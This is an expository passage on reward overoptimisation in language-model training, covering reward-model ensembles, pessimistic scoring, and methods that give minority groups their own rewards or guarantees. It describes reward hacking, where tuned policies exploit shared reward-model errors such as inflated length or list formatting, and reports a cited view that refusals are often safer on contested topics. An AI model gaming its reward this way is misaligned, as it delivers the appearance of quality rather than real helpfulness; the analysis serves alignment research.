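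Training several full models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also tried ensembles whose members share most of their parameters. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three small output layers on one shared 1.3-billion-parameter model achieved a gold reward similar to that of three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights) prevented reward hacking better than members that differed only in their output layer. However, sharing parameters may make the members' errors more alike.

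### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the tuned models' answers that no ensemble had prevented. They found several:

| Training goal | Change under the ensemble reward |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | About 50% of answers used a list format, compared with 8% in the preference data |
| Good summaries | Summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage they shared with the source also doubled |
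| Factual summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

In the summary data, the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. All the reward models learned this tendency and extended it to summaries much longer than any they had seen. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can be wrong in the same direction. If every member of an ensemble scored the extremely long answer from the earlier example at 8, the ensemble would select it, just as a single model does.

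### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab calculate how much shared error limits an ensemble. Suppose J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J². This equals σ² divided by the effective size:

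effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation (ρ) | 5 models count as | 20 models count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | None |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When the models in an ensemble have a correlation of 0.6, expanding it from five models to 20 has almost no benefit. In a test with real evaluators, Afrin and Shihab found that panels of four had an effective size of about 1.5.

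They then bound the damage from best-of-K selection. Let v be the variance of the ensemble's mean error across answers to a prompt, and suppose that these errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Apart from any constant offset, which cannot change the winner, the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most:

√(2v log K)

The proof has the same form as the proof of Aouad and colleagues' KL limit, with log K in place of the KL budget. The average loss of quality relative to the best available candidate is at most twice as large.

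The bound stays the same if v falls by the same factor that log K rises. An ensemble therefore lets the developer increase the number of candidates from K to Kⁿ, where n is the ensemble's effective size. If a single model is safe enough with 16 candidates, five models with independent errors have the same bound with 16⁵, or about a million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the number drops to about 59.

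Afrin and Shihab tested five evaluators on school mathematics problems, using 32 answers per problem from a small language model. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 held-out problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single evaluator, but this difference was not statistically significant. The ensemble did significantly better than the average of the five single evaluators, by 2.8 percentage points. No other way of combining the scores, including taking the minimum or penalising variance, did significantly better than the mean. The test was limited because only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

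### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Agreement between reward models does not show that they are right. Afrin and Shihab prove this by writing each model's score as true quality plus an error. Adding any function of the answer that averages zero to the true quality, and subtracting it from every model's error, changes neither the scores nor the disagreement between the models. The scores alone therefore can't show, for example, whether lists really improve answers or every model overrates them.

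If each error is the sum of a shared part and an independent individual part, then:

variance of the mean error = Var(shared) + Var(individual) / J

expected disagreement = Var(individual) · (J − 1) / J

Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble depends only on the individual part of their errors, so it gives no information about the shared part. If the shared part has variance 0.6 and the individual part 0.4, an ensemble of any size still has an error variance of at least 0.6.

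Detecting an error that all the models share requires an outside measure of quality, such as new human judgements. These judgements are noisy too, and the noise in a single set looks just like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab therefore use two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. They measure the models' errors against each one, and the covariance between the two results excludes the noise. To audit a reward for a small group, a developer could recruit two separate panels from that group and use their ratings as the two measures.

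### What an ensemble changes for a small group

For a minority group, the true quality of an answer is the group's own reward, so all models trained on the same pooled comparisons share the pooling gap as an error. In the 80/20 example, the pooled reward favours A by 0.03, although the minority strongly prefers B. With enough data, every seed gives the same 0.03 difference, so using the ensemble's mean, minimum or variance-penalised score leaves the minority's pooling gap at 3.03.

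The same ensemble can also have a different effective size for each group. Suppose each model's individual error has a variance of 0.4, and the pooling gap adds a shared variance of 0.1 for the majority and 3.6 for the minority. The correlation between the models' errors is then 0.2 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority, so five models count as about 2.8 independent models for the majority and 1.1 for the minority.

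An ensemble can do more about estimation error, but how much depends on how its members differ. Suppose a reward model has only 200 comparisons from a small group to estimate how much better one answer is than a standard answer. If the group is close to indifferent, the standard error of the estimated difference in reward is about 0.14. Five simple Bradley–Terry models fitted to the same 200 comparisons all give the same estimate, however unlucky the sample, so their disagreement is zero while the standard error is still 0.14. With neural networks, different seeds add some variation between training runs, and averaging reduces only this variation.

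The developer could instead give each model a different fifth of the data. Each model then has 40 comparisons and a standard error of about 0.32, and the mean of the five again has a standard error of 0.14. Splitting the data adds no information about the group, but it makes the uncertainty visible as disagreement between the models.

In PEPO, Barla and colleagues train several policies with a version of DPO, each on a separate subset of the data, and favour answers to which every policy gives a reasonable probability. PEPO outperformed standard DPO in their tests on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They prove a guarantee like that of χ²PO, but without assuming that the compared answers came from the reference policy. However, this guarantee also depends on how well the data cover an answer, so it offers little to a group whose preferred answers rarely appear in the data.

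Using more varied models also does not guarantee that their errors about a group will be independent. The 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested were all less accurate on text translated into African American Language. An ensemble of them could average out their individual mistakes, but probably not a weakness they all share.

### Uncertainty about a reward and disagreement between people

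A reward can seem unreliable because the developer has too little data to know what people want, or because people want different things. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare two answers and split evenly. The estimated difference in pooled reward is close to zero with a standard error of only 0.06, so there is little uncertainty about the pooled reward even though people disagree. If only ten annotators compare the answers and all choose the same one, there is no disagreement in the data, but what everyone else would choose is still very uncertain.

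An ensemble trained on pooled data mainly detects uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning to detect disagreement. For each answer, their model learns a range of possible rewards. One version learns a mean μ and a variance s², and predicts that the annotator prefers a to b with probability:

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The other version learns a probability for each of a set of evenly spaced reward values. In both versions, the spread remains if people continue to disagree, even with unlimited data.

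This spread also allows a form of pessimism. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the 0.01 quantile of their distributions, the value that only 1% of an answer's possible rewards fall below. They tested this on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data:

| Model and ranking rule | Harmful answer ranked higher on jailbreak prompts | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
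| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced values, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced values, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions did worse than the standard reward when ranked by the mean. The improvement came from using the low quantile, which heavily penalised answers that did well on helpfulness but poorly on harmlessness.

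The formula from Hahami and colleagues assumes that the variance measures uncertainty about a reward. The variance from distributional preference learning could also be used in the formula, but the formula would then penalise disagreement between people.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives a reward less weight both when an ensemble's value estimates differ and when annotators' ratings vary. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds and simulated robot-control tasks. The method assumes that a reward is more likely to be wrong where annotators disagree. That was reasonable in these tests, which had one true reward and simulated annotators. It is much less reasonable for a question such as whether to expand car-free streets, where both sides may be reporting their preferences accurately.

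Coste and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels similarly treat minority labels as errors. Suppose the gold model prefers one answer and the team flips 25% of the labels at random. The data then look the same as if 25% of annotators always wanted the opposite. Treating the minority labels as errors is correct if they were flipped at random, but it removes a group's preferences if those annotators meant what they chose. The 75% improvement therefore shows that ensembles work well with random labelling errors, but not that they handle conflicting preferences.

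*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) treats disagreement as possibly worth keeping. The researchers combine text classifiers for subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, and use performance on validation data to choose a setting that either encourages or suppresses differences between the classifiers. Cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly predictions match the annotators' mix of labels, was 40% to 78% lower than with other methods. The study did not involve reward models, but it shows that a developer can test whether to preserve disagreement before deciding to penalise it.

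### When pessimism works against a minority

Pessimism might penalise the answers a minority values most, because these answers are often contested or rare in the data. The studies above did not measure how pessimism affects separate groups of people, so the following argument is inferred from how the rules work.

For contested answers, the result depends largely on whether the minority likes or dislikes the answer. The table compares the earlier directions example with an illustrative version of the college admissions example, in which a chatbot either mentions the Pell Grant or leaves it out. The last two columns use the spread of rewards between people.

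| Answer | Majority's reward (80%) | Minority's reward (20%) | Average | Average − 0.5 × variance | 0.01 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A (stairs) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 0.5 |
| Route B (step-free) | 1 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1 |
| Mention the grant | −0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | −1.22 | −0.5 |
| Leave out the grant | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

In the directions example, the low quantile favours the step-free route, because route A is bad for people who find stairs difficult. For the grant, pessimism reverses the ranking by average reward and harms the minority. A low quantile can help a group avoid an answer it dislikes, but does not help it get an answer that others mildly dislike. (Methods that give each group its own reward can take a minimum over groups instead.)

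The variance penalty is also flawed because it penalises unusually high rewards as well as low ones. If low-income students valued the grant information at 8 instead of 4, its average reward would rise from 0.40 to 1.20, but its penalised score would fall from −1.22 to −4.58. A stronger preference would therefore leave the minority worse off under this rule.

The result also depends on where each group's zero lies. Suppose both groups give a reward of 0 to mentioning the grant, while the majority gives 0.5 to leaving it out and the minority gives −4. Every preference between the two answers is the same as before, but the low quantile is now higher for mentioning the grant. Comparing only these two answers cannot show which set of rewards is right. Comparing them with other answers may help by showing which of the two is more contested.

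Rarity causes a different problem, because the minimum underestimates an answer's advantage more when there are fewer comparisons. In the example with 200 comparisons split between five models, it underestimates the minority answer's advantage over the standard answer by about 0.37 on average, so the minority answer could lose even if it was truly better by 0.3. If a majority answer had 9,800 comparisons, the same rule would underestimate its advantage by only about 0.05.

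A variance penalty can change which answer scores highest only if uncertainty differs between answers to the same prompt. If the models are equally uncertain about every answer to a group's question, the penalty lowers all the scores by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the models all make the same error, the penalty is zero.

The main defence of pessimism is that it also protects a minority group from answers that a reward model overrates. Suppose five models score an extremely long answer at 8, 6, 1, −1 and −3. A developer who used only the first model to choose from 1,000 draws would often select that answer. The mean score of 2.2 is too low to beat the best ordinary answers, and the minimum of −3 is lower still. Such errors are more likely for a small group because its data is scarce, so it may benefit more from pessimism than the majority does.

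Whether caution helps overall depends on its strength. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as in the earlier normal-distribution example. The minority's preferred answer scores 1.5 with an error variance of 1.44, and a generic answer scores 0.5 with an error variance of 0.09. The formula from Gao and colleagues gives an expected quality of 0.61 for the minority's answer and 0.46 for the generic one. If the ensemble's variance matches the error variance, a penalty of λ = 0.5 leaves the minority's answer ahead, with a penalised score of 0.78 against 0.46. With λ = 1, the scores are 0.06 and 0.41, so the generic answer ranks first despite its lower expected quality.

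At β = 0.1, the default from Hahami and colleagues gives λ = 5, far above the break-even point of about 0.74. Strong optimisation makes overrated answers more dangerous, but a penalty that large would also reject many good answers that the developer has little data on. Collecting more comparisons from the group would reduce both risks.

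## Giving groups their own rewards or guarantees

More data alone does not close the pooling gap, so several methods keep the groups' preferences separate. They differ in what they maximise and in how much a developer has to know about the groups. Each still relies on something learned from limited data, which strong optimisation can exploit.

### Maximising the lowest group reward

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF as a remedy for the mismatch they had proved for single rewards. The method learns a separate reward r_u for each group u and trains one policy to:

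maximise (the lowest E[r_u(x, y)] of any group u) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The rule follows the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which judges an arrangement by how well it serves the people it serves worst.

The developer has to choose the number of groups but doesn't need to know who belongs to which. A clustering procedure assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives their recorded choices the highest probability, refits each reward model to its own annotators' comparisons, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. During policy training, the algorithm estimates each group's average reward under the current policy, then runs a PPO update on the reward of the group with the lowest average.

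In the directions example, with a negligible KL penalty, the best policy under this rule mixes the two routes. If a policy gives route A with probability a and route B otherwise, the majority's average reward is 1 + a and the minority's is 2 − 1.5a. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at a = 0.4, where both groups get 1.40. Maximising the 80/20 average gave the majority 2.00 and the minority 0.50.

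Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu 2 with three pairs of simulated groups. The clustering procedure sorted all the users correctly after four rounds. The table gives win rates against the untuned model, with GPT-4 again as the judge:

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal shares | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (first / second group) | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
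| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did best for the second group in every pair, with no visible loss for the first. But the paper describes its clusters as coming from evenly split users, so the fairer comparison is with the single reward trained on equal shares. In that comparison, the second group's advantage is 2 to 8 percentage points, while a win rate from 50 prompts has a margin of error of about 14 points.

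Clustering also needs several comparisons from each person. Suppose two equally large groups have opposite preferences, and people choose in line with their own group's reward 70% of the time. Even if the developer knew both rewards exactly, one comparison per person would put 30% of people in the wrong cluster. Five comparisons would reduce this to 16%, and fifteen to 5%.

### When the lowest reward is also the least accurate

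When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment, MaxMin-RLHF brought the minority close to parity with the majority only when the minority's share was about 20%. Giving a group its own reward removes the gap caused by pooling, but only the group's own comparisons can correct errors in that reward.

Maximising the minimum can make those errors more harmful. Suppose the reference policy in the directions example sometimes gives wrong directions that keep mentioning lifts. They are worthless to everyone, but the minority's reward model, trained on few comparisons, scores them at 4. In the 80/20 average, they score only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, less than either route, so strong optimisation abandons them. Under the MaxMin rule, the best policy combines them with route A, which the majority likes most:

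| Minority's reward model | Policy | Lowest estimated reward | Minority's true reward | Majority's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40% route A, 60% route B | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Overrates the wrong directions | 73% route A, 27% wrong | 1.45 | 0.36 | 1.45 |

The score that training maximises is slightly higher, but the minority is worse off than under the pooled average (0.50) or the reference policy (0.63), because the method designed to protect the minority has over-optimised the minority's own reward.

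Noise also affects which group the algorithm treats as worst off. Suppose ten groups are equally well served, and the standard error of the estimated average reward is 0.1 for nine of them and 0.7 for the tenth. The tenth group will have the lowest estimate about 42% of the time, rather than the 10% expected if the standard errors were equal. Much of the training then optimises the least accurate of the ten rewards.

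### Comparing reward levels between groups

Picking the group with the lowest reward assumes that all the groups' rewards share a zero, which comparisons do not supply. The choice of zero changes the MaxMin policy:

| Constant added to the minority's rewards | Share of route A | Majority's reward | Minority's reward, original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 40% | 1.40 | 1.40 |
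| +1 | 80% | 1.80 | 0.80 |

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that comparisons between groups are well defined because they assume a reward linear in fixed features. This assumption gives all groups' scores the same zero point, since an answer whose features were all zero would score zero for every group, but it doesn't show that two groups with the same score are equally satisfied.

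A developer could instead compare each group's gain over the reference policy, which does not depend on where the reward's zero is set. In the directions example, equalising the gains would mean giving route A 45% of the time. But gains still depend on the scale of each reward, which the Bradley–Terry model sets by how consistently people choose. A group whose members choose carelessly would seem to gain less from the same improvement.

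The missing zero also casts doubt on a theorem about how much data the MaxMin objective needs. Mukherjee and colleagues treat the group with the lowest reward as the group whose own KL-penalised best policy has the highest entropy. They conclude that the number of comparisons needed to identify this group grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest difference in entropy between it and any other group. But adding a constant to a group's rewards can make them the highest or the lowest without changing that group's best policy, so the lowest-reward group and the highest-entropy group cannot always be the same.

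### Learning shared traits from everyone's data

To help small groups, Mukherjee and colleagues keep the MaxMin objective but change the reward models. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that each group's reward is a weighted average of K trait rewards that the whole population shares, such as one for short answers and one for correct answers. In the notation used earlier for a group's reward weights:

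φ_u = B · w_u

Each column of the matrix B describes one trait. The vector w_u gives group u's mixture of traits as K non-negative numbers that add up to one. Everyone's comparisons help determine B. In the network, a shared linear layer represents the traits and feeds a separate output for each group.

Suppose a reward depends on 768 features of an answer. Learning a separate reward for a group then means estimating 768 numbers from that group's comparisons. If the developer already knows two shared traits, only the group's weight on one of them has to be estimated, because that determines the weight on the other.

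The paper gives every group an error bound that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the size of the whole dataset, rather than as 1/√N_u, where N_u is the size of the group's own data. For a group that supplied 200 of 10,000 comparisons, this would remove the sevenfold disadvantage. The bound looks too optimistic for very small groups, because the mixture w_u for a group with no comparisons could not be determined however large N became. The more realistic benefit is that fewer numbers have to be estimated from a small group's data.

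The method also requires known groups, or a clustering step beforehand, and helps only if the groups share traits. Because the weights cannot be negative, a group that dislikes what others like needs a trait of its own. The experiments had shared traits built in. For film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's reward was 30% brevity and 70% positive sentiment. For school mathematics, the majority's reward was 80% brevity and 20% correctness, and the minority's was 20% correctness and 80% teaching through guiding questions.

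The table shows how often each method's answers are better, by the minority's standard, than those of a policy trained on the true rewards. A method whose answers were equally good would score about 50%.

| Minority share | Films, MaxMin | Films, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
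| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 20%" comes from mathematics at a 5% minority share, where the difference was 20.4 percentage points. MaxMin-RLHF did worse at 5% than at 1%, despite having more data on the minority, so an unlucky training run may explain part of the difference. At shares of 15% and 20%, separate rewards did better in mathematics. Sharing may do more harm than good once a group has enough data of its own. Neither method exceeded 32%, so a large shortfall remained in every case.

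### Nash learning and the whole population

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses no rewards, so there are no zero points to set. It trains a model to predict how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer one answer to a prompt over another. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half of the time. This policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose policy gives the preferred answer wins.

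The paper argues that this policy can reflect diverse preferences better than a single reward can. In its example, members of group 1 always prefer answer B to A, members of group 2 always prefer A to C, and members of group 3 always prefer C to B. Each group chooses at random within the other two pairs. If the groups are the same size, each answer beats one of the others in two thirds of comparisons and loses to the other just as often, so no answer beats both of the others.

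Now suppose group 1 makes up 30% of the population and the other two groups 35% each. The pooled reward puts A slightly ahead, so strong optimisation gives A every time. The Nash policy gives A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. If group 1 were instead slightly larger than the others, the pooled optimum would switch from A to B, while the Nash proportions would barely change.

This even spread depends on the cycle between the answers. In the directions example, route A would win 62% of comparisons with route B, so without a KL limit, Nash learning would give everyone route A, just as maximising the average reward did.

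Even in the three-group example, no group has a guarantee of its own. If a policy always gave B, members of group 1 would prefer it to the Nash policy in 67.5% of comparisons. The Nash condition averages choices over the whole population, so one group's losses can offset another's gains.

Munos and colleagues also suggest that optimising preferences directly could avoid some reward hacking. But the preference model is still learned from a finite sample, so a policy could find answers whose win rate the model overestimates. The model would be least reliable on comparisons where the relevant data could have come mainly from a small group.

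### A guarantee for every named group

Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), the method in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extends the Nash guarantee to each group on a list. A lottery is a fixed set of probabilities over the candidate answers. Apart from a statistical error, no lottery within the KL limit should win more than half of a group's comparisons against the answers the policy gives its members.

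A developer could run Nash learning once per group if no one belonged to more than one group. But a woman over 45 who works from home belongs to at least three groups and receives only one answer. Learning separately for every combination of ten groups could create about 1,000 learning problems, many with hardly any data.

GLHF instead keeps one lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for all their groups. After a user compares two answers, the algorithm shifts the lotteries of that user's groups towards answers that do well against the current mixture, and gives more weight to groups whose lotteries beat that mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from all the training rounds.

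Let p be a group's share of the T users, and let a lottery's margin be the share of comparisons it wins against the policy minus the share it loses. With high probability, no permitted lottery has an average margin within the group of more than:

8√(RH / (T · p)) + 8RH / (T · p)

With m candidate answers, R is m − 1 if the algorithm chooses pairs based on the current policy, and m(m − 1)/2 if it chooses them uniformly at random. H increases with the KL limit, but only logarithmically with the number of groups. The first term is of order 1/√(T · p), so it is about 4.5 times as large for a 5% group as for the whole population.

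Suppose there are six answers, ten groups, 100,000 users and a KL limit of 0.5 nats. At 95% confidence, with pairs chosen by the algorithm, the error bound is 0.19 for the population but 0.91 for a group that makes up 5% of it. Lowering the group's bound to 0.19 would take about 2 million users. Since the largest possible margin is 1, the guarantee is nearly useless for a group with little data, although actual errors may be much smaller.

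With enough data, each group's distortion is at most about κ/2 when the choice sharpness κ is large, which matches the unavoidable loss for a whole population. The bound is tighter for groups whose members agree with each other. Suppose κ is 3, and a group's members would average a utility of 0.80 from their individual favourites and 0.75 from the best lottery they could share. The general bound on the group's distortion is 1.66, but the tighter bound is about 1.05.

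The researchers tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned each training participant's ratings into one comparison and used other people's ratings to measure distortion in six overlapping groups. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 different personas. The table shows the average distortion of the worst-served group, where 1 matches the best single lottery for that group:

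| Method | Coffee | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with the population as the only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, learning from the population as a whole left the worst-served group worse off than no training. When the researchers relaxed the KL limit in steps from 0.05 to 1 nat, Nash learning served the population better but served women, people aged 45 or over and people with low self-rated coffee expertise worse. This is the pattern from the directions example, measured with human ratings. However, the experiment didn't involve a language model, and the policy had only four options.

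These results assume that a given rating means the same to everyone. The researchers also chose the groups partly because their preferences differed from the population's, and compared GLHF only with methods that ignore groups. In the main test, simulated participants always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a limiting case for which the theory gives no finite bound. When choices were less reliable (κ = 4), the result for coffee was similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning.

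The gains also depend on knowing each user's groups at deployment. Given that information, a policy could send the majority along route A and the minority along route B, and both groups would get 2.00. Without group information, GLHF has to treat all users alike.

### Sets of rewards without named groups

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) represent different views without naming any groups, by learning a small set of weighted reward functions. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, the functions that score it higher should have a total weight of 70%. A set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between these two shares, taken over prompts and pairs of answers, is at most ε. Unlike the members of a pessimistic ensemble, which all estimate the same reward, these functions are meant to rank answers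 differently.

About 1/(4ε) rewards are enough. The paper's proof is based on picking k annotators at random and using each one's own reward. If a share p of the population prefers an answer, the share among k random annotators has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five rewards can therefore achieve ε = 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points.

The proof shows that such a set exists but not how to find it. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for one prompt with known vote shares, so researchers do not expect an efficient general algorithm. A calibrated set also does not reveal the real groups, because many different populations would produce the same shares.

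The team adds rewards one at a time. It trains the first on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error, and the algorithm readjusts the weights after every addition. The method needs several people to judge each pair, and the four test datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10 judgements per pair.

Sets of two to four rewards, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single ranking could. A single ranking assigns the whole vote to one answer, so its squared error is at least 0.16 when people split 60/40. The gains levelled off at around six rewards. The rewards in each set also ranked candidate answers differently from one another. The team used best-of-n selection as a stand-in for training policies, and did not ask people whether the selected answers represented them.

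A low average error does not guarantee a small group any representation. If 95% of annotators agree on every pair and 5% always want the opposite, a single reward for the majority has a squared error of only 0.0025 (0.05²). Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can remove outlier rewards, which disagree with most of the population, with a limited loss of calibration. The 5% group's reward would disagree with a randomly chosen annotator 95% of the time, so removing outliers could remove it too.

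Policy training also has to preserve the spread of views. Averaging the rewards' scores would produce a single reward again, so the developer trains a separate policy on each reward. The system can then show users answers from several policies (Overton pluralism), let them choose a policy (steerable pluralism), or select one at random according to the policies' weights (distributional pluralism).

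Random selection reproduces the vote shares only if each policy closely follows its own reward. Suppose one reward, with a weight of 80%, scores route A one point above route B, and another, with a weight of 20%, scores B one point above A. With a balanced reference policy and β = 1, each policy gives its higher-scoring route only 73% of the time, so users get route A 64% of the time. At β = 0.1, they get it 80% of the time, as intended. But this stronger optimisation also makes each policy exploit the errors in its own reward.

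### Who defines the groups

MaxMin-RLHF and GLHF can protect only the groups that a developer names or a clustering algorithm finds. Halpern and colleagues object that demographic traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that narrow groups may have too little data. Ali and colleagues collected toxicity ratings that support this objection, as raters with the same gender, ethnicity or political views often disagreed with one another.

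The choice of groups matters most under MaxMin-RLHF, because a group's influence does not depend on its size. Suppose a developer adds a group that makes up 1% of users and values no available answer above 0.3. Once every other group is above that level, the algorithm keeps training on this group's reward, even after that reward has reached its maximum. GLHF avoids this problem because it compares each group's outcome with what would be possible for that group. It can also cover many overlapping groups with little extra data, as long as none is too small.

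A sensible way to check a proposed grouping is to test whether it helps predict new comparisons. When the task is giving directions, "needs a step-free route" would pass, while "over 65" would probably do worse and would leave out a young person with a broken leg. P-GRPO lost its benefit when researchers assigned users to clusters at random, so grouping users does not help unless the groups differ in what they want.

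### What a developer has to record

The methods also differ in the personal information they use:

| Method | Needed in training | Needed when answering |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Annotators' groups, or several linked comparisons per annotator | Nothing |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Annotators' groups, known or clustered | Nothing |
| Nash learning | Nothing about groups | Nothing |
| GLHF | Each user's groups | Each user's groups |
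| Pairwise-calibrated rewards | Several people's votes on each pair | Nothing, unless users choose a policy |

GLHF can give each group in the directions example its best route because it uses the most information. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees* names custom instructions, settings and saved memory as possible sources of this information. Some group memberships, such as having a disability, are sensitive, and a system that infers them may do so wrongly or without the person's consent. For many tasks, a developer can have the assistant ask about the need instead. For directions, the assistant can ask whether stairs are a problem and does not have to record a disability.

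### What it costs the majority

When groups want compatible things, as in the film-review experiment, serving one need not harm the other. When they conflict and the policy cannot tell users apart, every gain for the minority costs the majority something. The directions example shows how much the choice of rule matters:

| Rule | Share of route A | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | 80/20 average |
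|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| Highest average that leaves the minority no worse off than under the reference policy | 92% | 1.92 | 0.63 | 1.66 |
| Random choice by population share | 80% | 1.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Highest minimum | 40% | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Under the MaxMin rule, each member of the majority loses 0.60 and each member of the minority gains 0.90. Some people would accept that trade when the minority is a fifth of the population, particularly if stairs stop its members from reaching the museum at all. But the rule would select the same policy if the minority were 1% of users, when 99 people would each lose 0.60 for every one who gained 0.90.

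Requiring that the minority be no worse off than before lowers the majority's reward by only 0.08. This floor also avoids comparing reward levels between groups, because it compares the minority's reward only with its own reward under the reference policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* describes a related 2026 method by Latham and Moharrami, which maximises the population's welfare subject to a minimum level for each protected group. A floor that relies on a learned reward is still open to over-optimisation, as in the example of the wrong directions about lifts. The developer would need new comparisons from the group to check that the floor holds.

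### Which preferences to serve

A group's reward is based on what its members choose, regardless of why they choose it. A method that gives step-free routes to people who need them could also give false medical claims to people who like hearing them. Even if a small group has been neglected, that is not enough reason to optimise for everything it prefers. The same caution applies to a majority's preferences. A developer can first hold answers to the same standards of accuracy and safety for everyone, then use group rewards only to choose between answers that meet them.

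On contested political questions, a policy that was given each user's opinions and served every group its favourite answer would send arguments against car-free streets to users who oppose them and arguments in favour to users who support them. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can create such echo chambers. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues, though they note that apparently neutral answers can be framed in a biased way.

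An answer that sets out both positions can serve both groups without any record of who belongs to which group. In the museum example, an assistant could likewise describe both routes and mention the stairs. Optimisation can favour such an answer only if the reference policy sometimes gives it and annotators have been able to compare it with the others.
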